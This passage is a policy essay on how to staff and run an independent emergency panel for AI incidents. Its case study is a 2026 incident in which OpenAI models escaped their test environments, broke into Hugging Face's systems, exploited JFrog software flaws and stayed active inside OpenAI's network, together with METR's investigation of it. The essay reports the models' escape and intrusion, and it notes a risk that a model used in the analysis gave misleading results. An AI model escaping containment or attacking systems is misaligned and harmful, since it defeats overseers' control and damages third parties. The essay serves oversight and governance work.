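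OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier suggested for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the models' behaviour. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. An emergency panel would need to know early whether there was such a pattern, because it affects whether other countries should expect similar break-ins.

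The investigators eventually received about 1,300 records of what individual copies of the models had done and reasoned, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

To get through this material in six days, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the break-in. METR warned that it could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was misleading. A panel that uses AI to read evidence should therefore also check where its tools come from. A form about human experts' interests would not cover this.

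METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about 400,000 dollars. It also disclosed that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledged that this concern had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

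This is more informative than most of WHO's summaries of interests, because it identifies the decisions that the interest affected. But these disclosures concern METR as an organisation, so before appointing any of the three to a panel, an organiser would also need to ask about their own shares, past jobs and consultancies.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the work an independent investigation. That describes the analysis fairly, but the terms were less independent because OpenAI set the dates and controlled access to the evidence. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so METR's report does not corroborate OpenAI's findings on questions that only OpenAI examined.

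### What a panel could have judged without OpenAI

Suppose a panel had met on 16 July and OpenAI had refused to cooperate. Hugging Face could have shown the panel its records, which included the address of an OpenAI server. The panel could have established that the break-in was serious and might have traced it to OpenAI. But it could not have learned which models were responsible, or whether someone had directed them.

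A panel would also have had a poor basis for saying that the danger was over. Hugging Face cut off the models' access on 13 July, so from its side the incident seemed to have ended. According to OpenAI's report, the models remained active inside OpenAI's network until 19 July. The panel could therefore have raised a provisional alarm using Hugging Face's evidence, but it would have needed OpenAI's evidence to call the alarm off.

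Even that alarm would have depended on the victim's technical skill. Hugging Face is an AI company, and it had already begun reconstructing the break-in with its own AI tools when OpenAI contacted it. A hospital would probably have had much less evidence to show a panel.

Hugging Face also had ties to OpenAI, which was one of its customers. In a post with updates on the incident, OpenAI (2026) says it admitted Hugging Face to a restricted programme for cybersecurity users and contributed to the firm's published account, which Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July. The cooperation probably made the account more accurate, but a panel could not treat the victim as a source fully separate from OpenAI.

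*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance. The earliest evidence was entirely inside OpenAI, so no outside panel could have acted on it unless the company had been required to report it.

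A legal right to the evidence would help investigators stay independent as well as give them access. METR had to consider whether developers would invite outsiders again, whereas investigators with a right of entry would have less reason to protect their relationship with developers. The EU's panel has an indirect form of this right, because the AI Office can demand documents on its behalf. But a legal right works only where a government can enforce it, and the developer, the victim and the computers may all be in different countries.

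### Six ways to fill the seats

The table gives a rough judgement of six staffing options, assuming that the organiser prepares each one before an emergency.

| Option | Independence | Knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar anyone with current developer ties | High for jobs and money | Weak on the newest models | Fast with a roster checked in advance |
| Admit them with disclosure and recusal | Depends on who judges the ties | Strong | Fast at first, with possible departures later |
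| Hear developers' staff as witnesses without a vote | High among the voters | Strong, but the developer selects the evidence | Depends on the developer's cooperation |
| Use government institutes | Free of company pay, but tied to a state | Good on testing, uneven elsewhere | Fast, because the staff are already in post |
| Use former employees after divestment and a waiting period | Moderate | Good on how developers work, but dated | Fast once the waiting period is over |
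| Pay a standing panel from public money or a levy | High if its funding is secure | Improves with practice | Fastest |

A ban on current ties would exclude METR's staff if free computing counted as a tie, even though by mid-August they probably knew more about these models' behaviour than almost anyone else outside OpenAI. The panel could still question Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for a morning and then deliberate without them. The organiser would also need to define a tie carefully, because shares in a developer are a clear reason for exclusion, while free computing that an evaluator used to examine the developer is a much weaker one.

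Disclosure and recusal would keep more specialists on the panel, but recusal works only if members know whose product is involved. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models, so a member who owned OpenAI shares would have had no reason to leave a meeting on 17 July. The organiser could treat a tie to any frontier developer as a conflict until it knew which company was responsible, which would amount to a ban in the first few days. Members with ties to other developers could return once that company was identified, although a rival's adviser might still gain or lose from the outcome.

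Hearing developers' staff as witnesses resembles the separation between advice and decision that Barbara Mintzes proposed for WHO in 2010. But witnesses can still shape a decision by choosing what to show. In early August the METR team had about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were complete, the team took 100 random messages that the models had written and tried to match each one to its author's record. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of those.

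OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the records covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, which the team used to trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. The team also probably identified who wrote six more. Outsiders can therefore detect gaps in a developer's evidence, but they need some complete dataset to check against and a developer that responds when they find a gap. This process took until 15 August, so a panel that met within 48 hours would have had to give provisional advice and return to the question.

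Government institutes can send people at once, and some already test frontier models. In its post on the break-in, OpenAI cited a British institute's evaluation of how well models such as GPT-5.6 Sol carry out long cyber operations. However, institute staff work for a state. OpenAI and Hugging Face are based in the United States, and other governments might not trust an American institute that said the danger had passed. Institutes from several countries could examine the same evidence and report to the panel without voting. Developers would probably resist giving security details to foreign governments, so the institutes would have to agree before an emergency on how to handle those details.

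Former employees know how developers work, but their knowledge of the models goes out of date quickly. Someone who left OpenAI a year before the break-in would have been gone for about ten months when the training runs that led to the main model began in May and June 2026. Their knowledge of the organisation would last longer. They might have known to ask whether a research team had seen something that the security team had missed, as happened in May. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so former employees who hold them would have to divest when they joined the roster, not when an emergency began.

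A standing panel would avoid most of these delays. One way to pay for it is a public fund with a compulsory levy, which the Parliamentary Assembly suggested in 2010. Suppose 20 members each cost 300,000 dollars a year, including overheads, and the panel ran ten investigations that each needed as much computing as METR's. This would cost 10 million dollars (6 million for staff and 4 million for computing). The panel could then pay for computing instead of accepting it as a favour, though it might still have to buy it from the company under investigation.

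The more serious objection is that a permanent panel might look for emergencies to justify its existence. Fixing its budget for several years, regardless of what it found, would weaken that incentive. So would having someone else decide whether to declare an emergency, as the Director-General does at WHO.

These options work better together. A core group of paid members with no current ties to developers could vote, developers' staff could testify, and institutes and former employees could help examine the evidence. The organiser could use disclosure and recusal only in the rare case where nobody without such ties had the necessary knowledge, and publish its reasons for each exception.

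### A roster of 160 people

Whether the voting core could be filled depends on the fields in which experts have ties. The next table starts with an invented roster of 160 people, about as many as the IHR roster had in 2010. It assumes that 80 of them have expertise relevant to a cyber incident and the other 80 specialize in subjects such as biology. The percentages are assumptions, not estimates from data. Each is a share of the people in the first column. Ties to "any developer" include ties to the affected one.

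| Expertise | On the roster | Tied to the affected developer | Left | Tied to any developer | Left | Free within 48 hours (half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and behaviour | 20 | 40% | 12 | 80% | 4 | 2 |
| Forensics and cybersecurity | 30 | 20% | 24 | 40% | 18 | 9 |
| Data centres and networks | 10 | 30% | 7 | 60% | 4 | 2 |
| Emergency planning, law and economics | 20 | 5% | 19 | 10% | 18 | 9 |
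| Total | 80 | | 62 | | 44 | 22 |

Under the strictest filter, 22 people would be available, enough for a panel of 15, but on average only two of them would be specialists in models. If each of the four specialists without ties has an independent 50% chance of being free, there is a 31% chance that fewer than two can come. If the panel excluded only people with ties to the affected developer, it would have 12 specialists to draw from, and that chance would be well under 1%. However, it could not apply this looser rule until it knew which developer was involved.

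Adding specialists to the roster would help without loosening the rule. With 40 model specialists instead of 20, and the same share of ties, eight would have no ties and the chance of getting fewer than two of them would fall to about 4%. Adding 20 lawyers instead would not help, so an organiser should count untied people in each field rather than on the roster as a whole. The calculation leaves out geography, which would make the search harder, and treats a small grant the same as a large shareholding.

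### What to publish, and when

The organiser could publish the roster of experts and their declared interests before any emergency, so that outsiders have time to spot undeclared ties. It could then name the panel's members on the day it convenes them. Experts should declare free computing, early access to models and confidentiality agreements as well as financial interests.

Security is a better reason for secrecy on an AI emergency panel than it was at WHO in 2009, because panel members might hold information that attackers want. METR (2026) disclosed two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems that year. In the March incident, attackers stole a key for using publicly available AI models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

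But hiding members' names would be a weak defence, since attackers can also target an organisation known to work with developers. Restricting access to the files would be safer. Members could read them at a secure site, much as METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices, and the organiser could keep secret who had access to which files. If a member faced a credible threat of violence, the organiser could delay publishing that person's name, but it should set a date for reviewing the delay and publish the member's interests in the meantime without identifying details.

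Announcing a recusal could reveal which company is involved, a problem WHO rarely has. If the panel privately learned that OpenAI's models were responsible and then announced that a member had recused herself because she owned OpenAI shares, the announcement would reveal the company's role. That could alert an attacker or move markets before the facts were clear. The panel could record the recusal at once and publish it when the developer's name became public, or after a fixed number of days if the developer stayed silent. It should also publish its reasons for letting other members with ties stay.

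Discussions should remain private, for the same reason as at WHO. As soon as it had told the governments concerned, the panel could publish its advice, its reasons and the number of members who disagreed. It could hold back details of an unrepaired software flaw until the maker had fixed it. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws its models had exploited in JFrog's software and helped check the repairs. A deadline of, say, 90 days would stop a slow repair from keeping the evidence secret indefinitely, and the panel would have to explain any extension.

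Someone other than the developer should decide what to remove from the published report. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general terms of the work. Several of the removals protected intellectual property rather than security, and OpenAI limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30. To address this, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A panel could make the same statement and label each removal as a security detail, a trade secret or personal information. Readers could then see whether a developer was citing security to withhold something merely embarrassing.
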